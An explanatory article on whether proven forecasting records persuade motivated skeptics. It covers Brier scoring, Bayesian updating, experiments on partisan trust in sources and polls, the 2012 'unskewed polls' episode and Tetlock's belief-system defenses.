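# Do proven forecasting records change the minds of motivated skeptics?

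## Track records, motivated skeptics and what a change of mind means

A track record is a set of dated predictions whose outcomes are known, so anyone can measure how accurate the predictions were. Weather services and bookmakers depend on such records. People who argue about politics, economics or technology mostly do without them, and forecasting researchers have long hoped to change that by asking opposing camps to make predictions and seeing whose are more accurate. Opponents have bet money on metal prices, global temperatures and progress in artificial intelligence, and tournaments have collected scored forecasts from people who disagree about the dangers of AI.

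Whether a forecasting record settles an argument depends on the people who turn out to be wrong. Some of them are motivated skeptics, who doubt a claim partly because they would lose something by accepting it, such as standing, money, a political identity or a theory they have spent a career on. The term isn't an insult, since motivated skeptics may be right and a claim's defenders usually have stakes of their own. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) defines motivated reasoning as the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach. In practice, people who reason this way judge evidence by the conclusion it supports as well as by how well it separates true from false.

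So the answer depends on how much a record should change a skeptic's mind, as well as on the skeptic's psychology. A skeptic can reasonably give little weight to a record that is too weak or too far from the point in dispute.

### Scoring a forecast

A prediction belongs in a track record only if people can later judge it right or wrong. Forecasters use "resolution" to mean both the moment of that judgment and the agreed rule for making it. For example, "The official unemployment rate for December will exceed 6%" resolves on the day the statistics office publishes the figure, while "Unemployment will get bad" is too vague to ever resolve.

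Careful forecasters also attach a probability, and the usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for one forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a probability of 0.9 scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and one who gave it 0.5 scores (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. If it does not happen, the first scores 0.81 and the second again scores 0.25.

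Because the penalty is squared, a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100% for effect, it rises to 0.30.

Short records are still noisy. A person who answers ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will get eight or more right about one time in eighteen. If enough pundits guess, a few will look gifted, and those are the ones whose predictions people repeat. A record therefore has to include every prediction the forecaster made, even the forgotten ones.

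### Which belief moves, and whose

Suppose an economist believes that rapid growth of the money supply causes inflation, and on that basis predicts that inflation will pass 5% next year. It reaches 6%. Nearly everyone now agrees that inflation passed 5%, and observers may think better of her as a forecaster, but they can still disagree about the original question of whether money growth causes inflation. A rival can call her lucky, or admit that she forecasts well and blame an oil shock for the inflation. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls arguments that protect a worldview from a failed prediction belief-system defenses. Some of these defenses are correct, since oil shocks do happen.

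People's existing views can also bias their judgment of a forecaster's competence. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) describes an experiment in which Kahan and two colleagues showed members of the public a series of highly credentialed scientists and asked whether each was an expert on global warming, nuclear waste or guns. Half the participants believed that a given scientist thought the risk was high, and half believed he thought it was low. Participants were more likely to judge him an expert if his supposed position matched the one common among people with their own cultural outlook. They saw no record of the scientists' accuracy, but other researchers have since given participants such records.

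An opponent who has argued the other side in public, or bet money on it, is in a different position from onlookers who may lean one way but haven't committed themselves. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) provides evidence for treating the two separately. Someone who weighs evidence evenly should reach the same conclusion whatever order the evidence arrives in, and the paper tests whether people do. In one study, 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans judged real ballot propositions. Some learned which party's politicians backed a proposition before reading a reason for or against it, and others learned this afterwards. If party loyalty distorted how people read the reason, the endorsement should have counted for more when it came first, but it did not.

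In the other study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the background information, people assigned to argue in favor were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the measure than people assigned to argue against. Among those who knew their side before reading, the gap was nearly 12%. Even a side assigned at random a few minutes earlier changed how people took in the same facts. A columnist who has held a side for twenty years would presumably find it harder to weigh the facts evenly, though an online survey cannot show how much harder.

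### How far a skeptic should move

Bayes' rule is the standard for an even-handed response to evidence. In the form Kahan uses, prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds. The prior odds are the odds a person gave the claim before seeing the evidence, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Take a skeptic who gives some claim a 2% chance, which is odds of 2 to 98. The claim's defender makes ten predictions and gets eight right. Suppose each prediction had a 0.8 chance of coming true if the claim is right and a 0.5 chance if it is wrong. Each success then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Eight successes and two failures give

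1.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 6.9.

The skeptic's odds rise from about 0.020 to about 0.140, or a probability of about 12%. She should now think the claim six times as likely as before, but still probably false. A poll that asked only whether she believed the claim would show no change. Another ten predictions with the same result would raise her probability to 49%. If seven of the first ten had been right, it would have risen only to 3.4%. Six would have counted slightly against the claim, because we would expect eight if it were true.

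Most real arguments are about the 0.5, the chance of each predicted event if the claim is false. Suppose the skeptic says afterwards that this chance was 0.7. The likelihood ratio then drops to about 1.3, and she need only raise her probability for the claim to 2.6%. If she puts the chance at 0.8, the same as the defender, the ratio is exactly 1 and she should not change her probability at all, however impressive the record looks. The record may still be good evidence that the defender forecasts well. A forecast that the skeptic writes down beforehand is very useful because it fixes a number she could otherwise choose once she knew the outcome. This is also why people who design such contests look for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger claim, and on which the two sides therefore expect different things.

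The multiplication also assumes that the ten outcomes are independent evidence. If all ten predictions depend on a single trend, they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one prediction.

### Why resistance does not prove bias

A skeptic who hears of the record and stays at 2% might have a motive for keeping her belief, or she might have good reasons. In Kahan's illustration, six imaginary people read a study whose result is three times as likely if humans cause climate change as if they do not. Rita, who starts by giving human-caused climate change a 1% chance, correctly moves to 3% and still disbelieves it. Ron correctly stays at 9% because he had already read the study and taken it into account.

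Distrust of the source can have the same effect as motivated reasoning. One person rejects a scientific report on warming because she wants warming to be false. Another sincerely wants the truth but rejects the report because she has little trust in climate scientists. Both end with the same belief, so a researcher who sees only what they believed before and after cannot tell them apart. Druckman and McGrath (2018) call this the observational equivalence problem in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*. More credible evidence might persuade the person who distrusts the source, but it would do little for the one who wants warming to be false.

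The economist Michael Thaler got round the problem by giving people messages that held no evidence about whether their source was truthful. In *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2022), participants answered factual questions on politically charged subjects. One question gave the American murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, as 54 per million and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants had to give the figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them that the true answer was above or below their guess. It came from one of two sources picked at random, "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants rated the chance that it came from True News. Thaler paid them by a rule with the same squared penalty as the Brier score, so that honest ratings earned the most.

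A participant who thinks the true answer is equally likely to be above or below her guess has no reason to find "greater" more believable than "less". Her earlier beliefs cannot explain a difference, because her guess already reflects them. Distrust of one source cannot explain it either, because she does not know which source sent the message. If she still puts more trust in the message that suits her party, the only remaining explanation is that she wants it to be true.

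Among the 987 participants who passed the attention checks in Thaler's experiment, those with a party preference rated messages that favored their side 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that went against it (standard error 0.6 points). The gap appeared on eight of nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Participants also trusted false messages 6 points more than true ones, because their guesses already tended to err in the direction they preferred and the false messages pointed further that way. This pattern disappeared on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later and got the same main results.

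Thaler's experiment is about as clean a demonstration of motivated reasoning as any in the field, and the effect is moderate. In terms of the skeptic's example, a gap of 9 points means that people treated a welcome message as if it had roughly 1.4 times the weight of an unwelcome one. That bias would reduce a likelihood ratio of 6.9 without canceling it. But the participants were anonymous online workers who had never defended their guesses to anyone.

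### Do partisans resist evidence at all?

Recent experiments suggest that unwelcome facts can change partisans' minds to some extent, although many political scientists long thought that presenting such facts was useless or counterproductive. In *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Kim 2025), 1,514 Americans read an article claiming that the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, was raising medical costs, an article claiming that it was holding them down, or an unrelated text. Democrats and Republicans both moved toward the position their article argued. Their beliefs about costs, support for the law and approval of Obama's handling of health care all shifted, but their overall rating of him as president did not. Eighty days later most of the change had faded, and the effects of welcome information had lasted no longer than those of unwelcome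 information.

Kim's second experiment, with 4,506 people, added hostility by having some participants first write about what they disliked in the other party and giving some a version of the article that contained insults. Unwelcome information moved attitudes by 6 percentage points in the calm condition and 3 in the hostile conditions, while welcome information moved them by 4 and 7. Hostility thus pushed the parties a further 7 points apart after they had read the same facts. Kim also simulated how unbiased Bayesians would have responded. The calm readers matched the simulation closely, but those in the hostile conditions did not. In New Instruments' *The Fairest Test*, a political scientist who trained among the leading proponents of motivated reasoning describes a similar result from experiments run with Patrick Liu. They used a language model to write counterarguments on the issues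 each participant cared about most. Mild counterarguments made people less certain of their views, and vitriolic ones hardened those views.

Kim's samples came from an online labor market and his main topic was a single law, so the exact figures may not hold for other people or issues. The comparison still matters for public predictions, because defenders who have just been proved right often take some pleasure in announcing it.

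Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They surveyed 2,000 Americans on nine issues. For each issue, one group saw a true statistic before giving their political views, another said what they would think if the statistic were true, and a control group gave their views without seeing it. *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information*, in UCLA Anderson Review, describes one example. In 2020, the two largest American cities with Democratic mayors had 6.7 murders per 100,000 people, and the two largest with Republican mayors had 13.5. People who considered these figures as a hypothetical said they would substantially change their opinion on whether Democratic mayors' policies lead to crime. People who learned that the figures were true gave the same answers as the control group. Across the issues, the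 gap between predicted and actual change came mostly from facts that were awkward for the respondent's own side.

That gap may also exist because people like to appear open-minded, as Lilley and Wheaton suggest. If so, the hypothetical answers may exaggerate how much a single statistic ought to count. Kim's readers, who did change their views, saw four pieces of evidence. Still, wanting to appear open-minded would not by itself explain why the gap came mostly from awkward facts.

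Lilley and Wheaton also tried a remedy that resembles a bet. At the end of the survey they told the hypothetical group that the statistic was true and asked again. People largely kept their word on the question for which they had already said how they would respond, but the change did not carry over to a closely related question. For example, someone who had said how the share of black Americans among people killed by police would affect their view of racism in policing had made no commitment about police budgets. A week later even the direct commitments had weakened. A public bet similarly commits the loser only on the question as written.

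Some apparent resistance is a refusal to say what one believes. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked Americans factual questions about the economy during George W. Bush's presidency and measured how far errors that flattered the respondent's party outnumbered errors that did not. The difference was 11.5 percentage points under ordinary survey conditions and 6.1 points when the researchers paid one or two dollars for each correct answer. In the 2008 survey, a plain request for accuracy worked about as well as the money. Adding Bush's name to the questions roughly halved the effect of both, though that reduction could be due to chance. Part of the partisan gap therefore came from people favoring their party over the answer they thought was correct. A bet or a scored forecast also rewards accuracy, so it may show what an opponent expects more reliably than an interview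 would. Once the result is in, the opponent usually has no such incentive to write what he believes, and his own side is reading.

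## Experiments that set a source's accuracy against its politics

Unlike Kahan's experiment, *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) let participants see how accurate each of four sources was. They could also see how far each source shared their politics, and then had to decide whose advice to take. They were sorting colored shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps", categories the researchers had made up. Politics had no bearing on the task, so preferring a source because it shared their politics was a mistake.

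### An accurate opponent and a like-minded guesser

The participants, Americans recruited online, first worked through 160 trials, half of them shapes and half political statements. For a shape, the participant decided whether it was a "blap", saw one source's answer, and then learned whether each answer was right. For a statement, such as the claim that lowering the voting age would get young people interested in politics, the participant agreed or disagreed and then saw the source's opinion. The sources were four computer programs, each shown as an animal photo, but participants thought they were people who had done the task earlier. Two of them agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on only 20%. In each pair, one source classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, the rate expected by chance.

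Each participant saw 20 shape answers from each source. By the calculation in the previous section, a source that is right 80% of the time is about 47 times as likely as a guesser to get exactly 16 of 20 correct. That is strong evidence for anyone who kept count, but few people can keep four tallies in their heads while sorting shapes themselves.

The second stage used 120 new shapes and gave no feedback. For each shape, participants guessed, chose which of two sources to consult, saw that source's answer and could then change their own. The researchers had promised a bonus of $2.50 to $7.50 for good performance, so participants had a reason to choose the more accurate source. Marks and colleagues ran the experiment on 97 people, then repeated it with small changes on 101. In each cell of the table, the first figure comes from the first run and the second from the repeat.

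| Source | Share of choices | Competence rating (0–100) | Answers changed when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% right | 33% / 33% | 75 / 72 | 62% / 58% |
| Like-minded, 50% right | 30% / 27% | 69 / 67 | 57% / 45% |
| Opposed, 80% right | 24% / 23% | 63 / 62 | 58% / 52% |
| Opposed, 50% right | 13% / 18% | 56 / 58 | 42% / 41% |

Participants with no preference would have consulted each source 25% of the time. Overall, people consulted the accurate sources more than the guessers. But in the first run they consulted the like-minded guesser more than the accurate opponent, 30% to 24%. In the repeat the rates were 27% and 23%, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.11).

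The competence ratings were more consistent. In both runs, participants rated the like-minded guesser as more competent than the accurate source with opposing politics. The accurate sources were right 30 percentage points more often than the guessers, but participants rated them only 4 to 7 points higher. Shared politics, which was irrelevant to the shape task, raised ratings by 9 to 13 points.

The way the researchers excluded participants probably exaggerates the effect of politics. Before the second stage, participants had to identify which sources were more similar to them, and the researchers dropped those who made more than one mistake in twelve. That removed 57 of 154 people in the first run and 85 of 186 in the repeat. The researchers did not similarly test whether people had noticed which sources were accurate, so they kept those who had followed the politics closely and may have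 dropped some who were concentrating on the shapes.

The accurate opponent did better in the last column. In the first run, when participants consulted it and it disagreed with them, they changed their answers about as often as they did for the like-minded guesser. In the repeat, they changed them somewhat more often for the opponent. But participants chose which source to consult, and those who picked the opponent may already have thought well of it.

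### Trust from outcomes and trust from agreement

Marks and colleagues drew on an earlier experiment about how people credit a forecaster who disagrees with them. In *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*, Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 25 people as they bet on whether a person or a computer algorithm would correctly predict the next movement of an imaginary financial asset. Participants won or lost a dollar on each bet. Each forecaster had a fixed chance of being right, whatever the asset did, so the best strategy was to count the forecaster's hits and misses.

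The participants' bets fitted a different strategy, in which they adjusted their opinion of a forecaster when they saw the forecast, according to whether they agreed with it, and again when they learned the outcome. They were more likely to back a person who had made a correct prediction they agreed with than one who had made a correct prediction they disagreed with. Marks and colleagues summarize the second kind of prediction as earning people barely any credit. Algorithms got about the same credit for correct predictions whether or not participants had agreed with them, but participants penalized algorithms more than they penalized people for wrong predictions they had disagreed with. These results are tentative because there were only 25 participants, and the difference in credit for correct human predictions only just passed the usual statistical threshold.

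If the pattern holds more widely, predicting well would be a poor way to win an argument. Opponents would give the least credit to correct predictions they disagreed with when they heard them, even though those predictions ought to count most with them.

The same habit does not quite explain the blap results, because all four sources agreed with the participant on about half the shapes. Marks and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which people who like someone for one quality assume the person has other good qualities.

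Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, distinguish two ways of deciding whom to trust. The first relies on outcomes, as when we learn how reliable a pregnancy test is by comparing its results with who turns out to be pregnant. The second relies on one's own beliefs, as when a stranger tells you that the Earth is flat and you trust the stranger less without waiting for any outcome. The second method is often sensible, and for many claims it is the only one available because we never learn the outcome.

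It can also go wrong without any bias or motive. Von Sydow and colleagues studied a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson in which a person revises her belief and her trust in the source together. Suppose she gives a claim probability *p* and thinks a source is right with probability *t*. When the source asserts the claim, her new probability is

*tp* / (*tp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)).

She also changes *t*, raising it if the source said something she already thought likely and lowering it otherwise. The skeptic from the previous section gives a claim a 2% chance. If she starts with a trust of about 0.67, the value the researchers gave their simulated people, the source's first assertion raises her probability to 3.9% but lowers her trust to 0.51. A second assertion leaves her probability almost unchanged, at 4.1%, and lowers her trust to 0.41. She now thinks the source is wrong more often than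 right, so a third assertion lowers her probability to 2.9%, and each later one lowers it further.

The researchers simulated networks of 50 such people, each of whom received partly reliable evidence about a true claim and heard from neighbors. At first, those who kept revising their trust approached the truth faster than those whose trust stayed fixed. But some networks split into two lasting camps, because each camp had come to treat the other's statements as evidence for the opposite.

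The participants in the blap experiment let agreement on other matters raise or lower their trust, even though they had an outcome for every shape. A track record like this should have broken the loop, because it gave them outcomes to judge by.

### Sincere mistakes or motivated ones

Participants seem to have followed like-minded sources largely because they honestly but wrongly thought those sources were better at the shape task. When Marks and colleagues statistically held competence ratings constant, political similarity no longer predicted whose disagreement changed a participant's answer. This doesn't rule out that participants rated opponents as less competent because they disliked giving them credit.

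Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, designed a test to tell the two apart. In January and February 2021, they had 1,605 Democrats and 1,601 Republicans rate ten nonpolitical news headlines, one of them about a cardiologist's warning against the keto diet, on a seven-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true." Participants then saw the rating of an adviser, identified as either a Republican who had voted for Donald Trump or a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden, and could revise their own. The advice was always excellent because it equaled the average rating of three professional fact-checkers. The researchers assigned advisers at random, which avoided a problem in Marks and colleagues' study, where participants had picked their own.

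Democrats moved less toward the advice when it came from a Trump voter. The difference was about 0.08 on a measure that gives 0.67 to someone who moves all the way from a rating of 7 to an advised 5. Republicans listened to both kinds of adviser about equally. Zhang and Rand did not expect this difference between the parties, and they warn that their online volunteers may not represent either one. The timing may also have mattered, since they collected the data in the weeks after Trump supporters stormed the Capitol.

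Zhang and Rand offered half the participants up to one cent for an accurate final rating and the other half up to $10, a large sum for a six-minute survey. People who know an opponent's advice is good but dislike taking it should take it for $10, while people who sincerely think it is bad should still discount it. The larger bonus did not shrink the gap between advisers. Democrats asked which party's voters had done better at the task also favored their own side just as strongly for $10 as for a cent, although the two parties' average errors in the study were almost identical. Unlike some of the respondents whom Prior, Sood and Khanna paid for correct answers, these Democrats seem to have meant what they said.

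Zhang and Rand then gave people a short track record. They told participants that in 17 of 20 comparisons between a Democrat and a Republican, the member of one party had judged the news more accurately, and they varied which party it was. Participants who heard that their own side had been more accurate raised their estimate of its superiority by about 12 percentage points. Those who heard that the other side had been more accurate shifted about 19 points toward that side. Partisans therefore accepted a clear record that favored their opponents. The larger shift does not show that people prefer unwelcome news, because participants had started out favoring their own party and so had further to move toward the other.

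This is the most hopeful result among these experiments, and it differs sharply from the blap studies. Presentation may explain part of the difference. Marks and colleagues' participants had to work out the record from scattered trials, while Zhang and Rand's received the totals in one sentence from researchers with no obvious stake. In a public dispute, the forecaster who did well, or one of his friends, often publishes the totals.

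Zhang and Rand did not test whether participants took more advice from the other side once their opinion of it improved. They also point out that $10 might not have been enough to overcome a strong dislike, and that motives could have shaped the Democrats' belief long before the experiment began. Motivated skeptics want a particular answer, but nobody in either study had a reason to want one about a shape or a diet.

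### Polls that partisans want to be wrong

Voters often have a forecasting record to consult when they read election polls. Pollsters publish dated estimates that readers can soon check against the vote count, and millions of people badly want one of the two possible results. Strictly, a poll measures opinion on the day, but most readers treat it as a forecast.

Madson and Hillygus (2019), in *All the Best Polls Agree with Me*, tested how much a poll's result affects its credibility. In October 2016 they showed members of a national survey panel a presidential poll with Hillary Clinton leading Donald Trump by either 47% to 46% or 51% to 42%. Participants rated the poll's accuracy, trustworthiness and informativeness, and the researchers combined these ratings into a 13-point credibility scale. Clinton's and Trump's supporters rated the close poll about equally, but Clinton's supporters rated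 the poll with the larger lead about three points higher than Trump's supporters did.

Their second experiment, on 600 online workers in April 2017, concerned a proposal to register immigrants from Muslim countries. Participants saw what looked like a Gallup poll showing the public evenly split, 61% to 34% in favor, or 61% to 34% against. People whose view matched the majority rated the poll two to three steps more credible than people whose view did not, although every version carried Gallup's name and the same description of its methods.

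Madson and Hillygus conclude that motivated reasoning biases how people judge polls, but some of the difference could arise without it. A Trump supporter whose friends and neighbors all back Trump may sincerely expect a close race, and so should doubt a poll with a nine-point gap. Thaler's experiment excluded this possibility by first asking people for their best guess, which the poll experiments did not do.

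In the first experiment in *If my candidate is behind, the poll must be biased* (Kuru, Traugott and Pasek, 2016), 299 people compared two polls of equal quality, one with Clinton ahead by 49% to 43% and one with Trump ahead by the same margin. Seventy percent recognized that the polls were equally accurate. Almost everyone else preferred the poll in which their own party's candidate was winning.

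Another 320 people compared a large, nationally representative poll with a poor online one and read an expert's explanation of why the first was better. Republicans and Democrats accepted the expert's verdict when the better poll had their own candidate (Trump or Clinton) ahead. When it had the other candidate ahead, the expert's criticism of the poor poll only brought partisans to rate the two, on average, as equally accurate.

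For a 2017 paper, *Motivated Reasoning in the Perceived Credibility of Public Opinion Polls*, the same researchers showed 1,211 American adults polls on gun control and abortion. People whose opinion was in the minority found the polls less credible, especially if they knew more about politics. It made no difference whether the report came from Fox News or MSNBC. Details of the polling method may have reduced the bias, and a later experiment gave some support to this. According to the University of Michigan's *Voters agree with polls that favor their candidates* (2019), the three researchers showed more than 900 people pairs of election polls that varied in quality and in who was leading. Better-educated participants were better at identifying the high-quality polls, and less-educated participants showed less bias when the two polls differed in quality.

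The pattern also appears outside the United States. Traugott (2024), in *Public Perceptions of Poll Results Don't Necessarily Depend on Data Quality*, lists similar results from Mexico and England, and adds that the effect in the United States seems stronger among conservatives and more polarized people. In Turkey, Dawson's *Perceptions of opinion poll credibility* found that government supporters gave more credit to polls that had their party ahead, while opposition supporters cared much more about where a poll had appeared. *Do You Believe in Polls After All?* (2025), a study of 1,600 people in Austria, found no significant difference in credibility between media sources.

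All of these experiments measured what people thought of a poll. What they learned from it is a separate matter, and here the results are less gloomy. Stoetzer, Leemann and Traunmueller (2022), in *Learning from Polls During Electoral Campaigns*, gave people a series of polls from an imaginary race and asked after each one what support they expected the candidates to have. They describe learning with a simple rule:

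new expectation = old expectation + *d* × (poll result − old expectation).

Here *d* is the rate of adaptation, which ranges from 0 for someone who ignores the poll to 1 for someone who fully adopts its result. Participants generally gave new polls more weight than their earlier expectations, and people whose expectations started far apart tended to converge.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied which party's candidate was ahead. Democrats adapted quickly when their candidate was winning and slowly when she was losing. They held on harder to what they had expected before, rather than regarding the unwelcome polls as less precise.

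Stoetzer and colleagues conclude that frequent polling eventually removes most partisan differences in expectation, provided that support stays stable. Suppose two voters expect their candidate to have 52% support and then see three polls in a row that put it at 46%. If one moves 60% of the way toward each new poll and the other moves 30%, they will expect 46.4% and 48.1% after the third poll. A dozen more polls at 46% would bring both close to that figure. Real voters, however, can avoid polls they dislike, which the study's participants could not.

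### Experiments on a forecaster's own record

These poll experiments varied the result, the news outlet, the method and an expert's opinion, but none varied how accurate the pollster had been before. Madson and Hillygus note that specialists judge a poll partly by the polling firm's reputation, though no participant learned how close the firm had come at earlier elections. Very few experiments randomly assign a past record to a named pollster or pundit and then measure whether opponents believe the next prediction. The blap studies do vary past accuracy, but they don't test whether it makes a political claim more believable.

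Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, come fairly close. In the autumn of 2020, they showed 2,497 American participants an invented news outlet called 24hr Nation. They told some participants that it had won an award for independent journalism, and later that it met every standard of a media-rating service. They told others that it had won an "Ignoble Press Award" and violated basic standards. A control group saw only its name and logo. The participants then read opinion articles from its editors.

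The outlet's reputation changed people's trust in it more consistently than it changed their opinions on policy. A bad reputation lowered trust by about half a point on a five-point scale, and roughly half of the effects of both reputations remained about six days later. A good reputation made some articles on gun control and trade more persuasive, mainly those that argued for the conservative side. It did not make an article about subsidies for shorter working hours more persuasive, although the researchers had expected people to be easier to sway on that unfamiliar issue. The experiment is indirect evidence about forecasting records, because an award is not a record of correct predictions and the outlet had no history with either party.

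### The "unskewed polls" of 2012

The 2012 American presidential election provided a kind of public test that the experiments lack. Most polls had Barack Obama narrowly ahead of Mitt Romney, and the statistician Nate Silver used them to forecast an Obama victory. Dean Chambers, a conservative activist, thought the polls contained too many Democrats. On his website, UnSkewedPolls.com, he recalculated them as though almost equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would vote, which put Romney ahead. His argument was a hypothesis about turnout that the election could test.

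Obama won, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by six points in the exit polls. Chambers conceded the next day, with unusual speed and precision. He told an interviewer that "Nate Silver was right, and I was wrong", according to Outside the Beltway's *Dean “Unskewed Polls” Chambers*. He also wrote that his assumption about turnout was mistaken and that those who had expected a Democratic advantage of five or six points were correct, according to Talking Points Memo's *‘Unskewed Polls’ Founder Admits He Was Wrong*.

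Chambers soon returned to his wider view of the election. Within a week, Daily Kos' *UNSKEWED polls back to skewing* (2012) reported that his site was running a headline about whether "massive Democrat vote fraud" had stolen the election. Daily Kos is a left-wing blog with reason to mock him, but Chambers confirmed the change himself. The following year, according to Talking Points Memo's *‘Unskewed Polls’ Founder*, he wrote that his analysis had been incomplete because he had not allowed for voter fraud and the suppression of Romney's voters, which he said had won Obama the election.

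This is a weak belief-system defense. The pollsters did their interviews before anyone cast or counted a fraudulent vote, so if fraud had produced Obama's margin, their errors would have had to match the fraud by coincidence. The simpler explanation is that the polls measured a real lead. The outcome had changed Chambers's mind about the make-up of the electorate, the one assumption it tested directly, but he found a new reason to believe that Romney should have won. In the University of Michigan's account, Pasek describes how this can happen on a larger scale, when voters who trust only welcome polls are surprised on Election Day and may take their surprise as proof of cheating.

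Chambers did not speak for all conservatives. In RedState's post-mortem *Sometimes It Really Is Different This Time* (2012), a conservative commentator recalled criticizing the unskewing method before the election as "more alchemy than science" and complained that liberals were now portraying everyone on the right as a denier of polls. Someone who had doubted particular polls for better reasons had less to retract. The method failed, but Traugott reports that people were "unskewing" polls again in 2024.

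### How much the public trusts polls after a miss

Surveys of trust in polls give a rough idea of what the wider audience takes from such episodes. Madson and Hillygus mention that in 1956, 71% of Americans thought polls were right most of the time. In 2017, after Trump's unexpected victory, 37% of registered voters had a great deal or a good amount of trust in them. The fall does not closely follow the polls' accuracy. People remembered that Clinton had been expected to win, but formal evaluations cited by Madson and Hillygus found that national polls were slightly more accurate in 2016 than in past elections, though state polls were considerably less accurate.

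After Trump's second victory in 2024, Rasmussen Reports' *Voters Don't Trust Polls Very Much* found that 10% of likely voters had a lot of trust in polls sponsored by television networks and other large media organizations, 33% had some, and 51% had little or none. A plurality suspected that pollsters had been trying to help Kamala Harris's campaign. Rasmussen is a polling firm and competes with the pollsters it was asking about. One of the questions it put to the 1,083 respondents, listed in Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2025), asked how likely it is that pollsters adjust their results "to fit media political narratives", which invites a suspicious answer.

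Responses to a softer question were more favorable. In September 2025, Digital Content Next's *The trust gap in polling and how to close it* (2025) found that 65% of 775 American adults had at least some confidence in the accuracy of polls. The wording of these questions differs too much to show a trend, and none of them measures whether people knew how accurate the polls had been.

Republicans' trust in vote counting, a related subject, rose after the 2024 election. In an October 2024 survey, about two in ten Republicans were confident that the presidential votes would be counted correctly nationwide. In a survey after Trump won, about six in ten were confident that they had been, according to PBS News' *Republicans’ trust in U.S. elections jumps after Trump’s win, AP-NORC poll finds*. The way officials counted votes had hardly changed between the two surveys. But part of the jump was reasonable,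 because the Democrats' loss was real evidence against the suspicion that officials would rig the count for them.

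## What people do when their own predictions fail

Experts with far better credentials than Dean Chambers also found new reasons for old beliefs when the Cold War ended. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls how American experts argued about the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Liberals worried that Ronald Reagan's hard line was pushing the Soviet leadership back toward Stalinism. Conservatives thought the West could contain the Soviet Union but its system would never change. Neither camp expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's, yet afterwards nearly everyone felt vindicated. Conservatives, for example, said American pressure had driven the Soviets to transform.

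Vague expectations make this kind of revision easy. Tetlock therefore asked experts to attach probabilities to their forecasts, and later asked them how they interpreted the results.

### Specialists who were wrong about three countries

Tetlock described one round of these interviews in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998). Specialists on the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada had told him what they expected to happen in the country they studied and how sure they were. In 1988, for instance, he had asked Sovietologists whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993. He interviewed the specialists again about five years later, when the outcomes were known. The economist Bryan Caplan reports in *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, on Bet On It, that experts who said they were at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time.

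Caplan also quotes Tetlock's finding that forecasters with more reason to be surprised by events remained nearly as confident in their understanding of political causes as those with less reason. Forecasters who were wrong accepted the outcome, since nobody could deny that the Soviet Union had collapsed, but they kept the theory behind their forecast and defended it in four main ways.

Some forecasters said that background conditions had changed. Most political forecasts assume that other things will stay the same. A specialist who had expected white minority rule in South Africa to last could argue that the end of the Cold War removed one of the government's main justifications for it, and that no theory of South African politics should have to predict the fall of the Berlin Wall.

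Others said that the predicted event had almost happened. Experts who had expected the Communist Party to stay in power could point to the August 1991 coup against Gorbachev, which collapsed within days but might have saved the regime if it had succeeded. Those who had predicted the breakup of Canada could cite the 1995 referendum, in which Quebec voted against sovereignty by about one percentage point.

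A specialist could also say that the event was still coming. Someone who had predicted civil war in South Africa might argue that Nelson Mandela's personal authority had only postponed it.

The remaining defense was that politics is too unpredictable for a failed forecast to count against a theory. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, notes that forecasters who began by thinking they were good at forecasting sounded by the end like radical skeptics about it. Caplan asks why they had assigned such high probabilities in the first place.

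The "almost happened" defense appealed most to experts who scored high on a combined measure of need for closure and simplicity, meaning that they want definite answers and prefer explanations with few exceptions. In another study in the same article, Tetlock asked experts about moments when history might have taken a different course. The same kind of expert tended to reject these near misses when they threatened a favored theory of the past.

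### When a defense is reasonable

Tetlock cautioned that some of these defenses may be justified. If a specialist predicted that one event would follow another, and the earlier event never happened, her prediction was not tested and she has no reason to change her mind. A referendum lost by one point is better evidence for a theory that predicted a separatist win in Quebec than one lost by twenty.

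A fair-minded person would apply the same standard to forecasts that came true. If a one-point margin excuses those who predicted Canada's breakup, it should also count against those who were sure the country would hold together. Caplan reports that experts who had been right very rarely conceded that they had almost been wrong. Collins observes that those who had been wrong pleaded near misses for themselves but almost never made that excuse for a rival.

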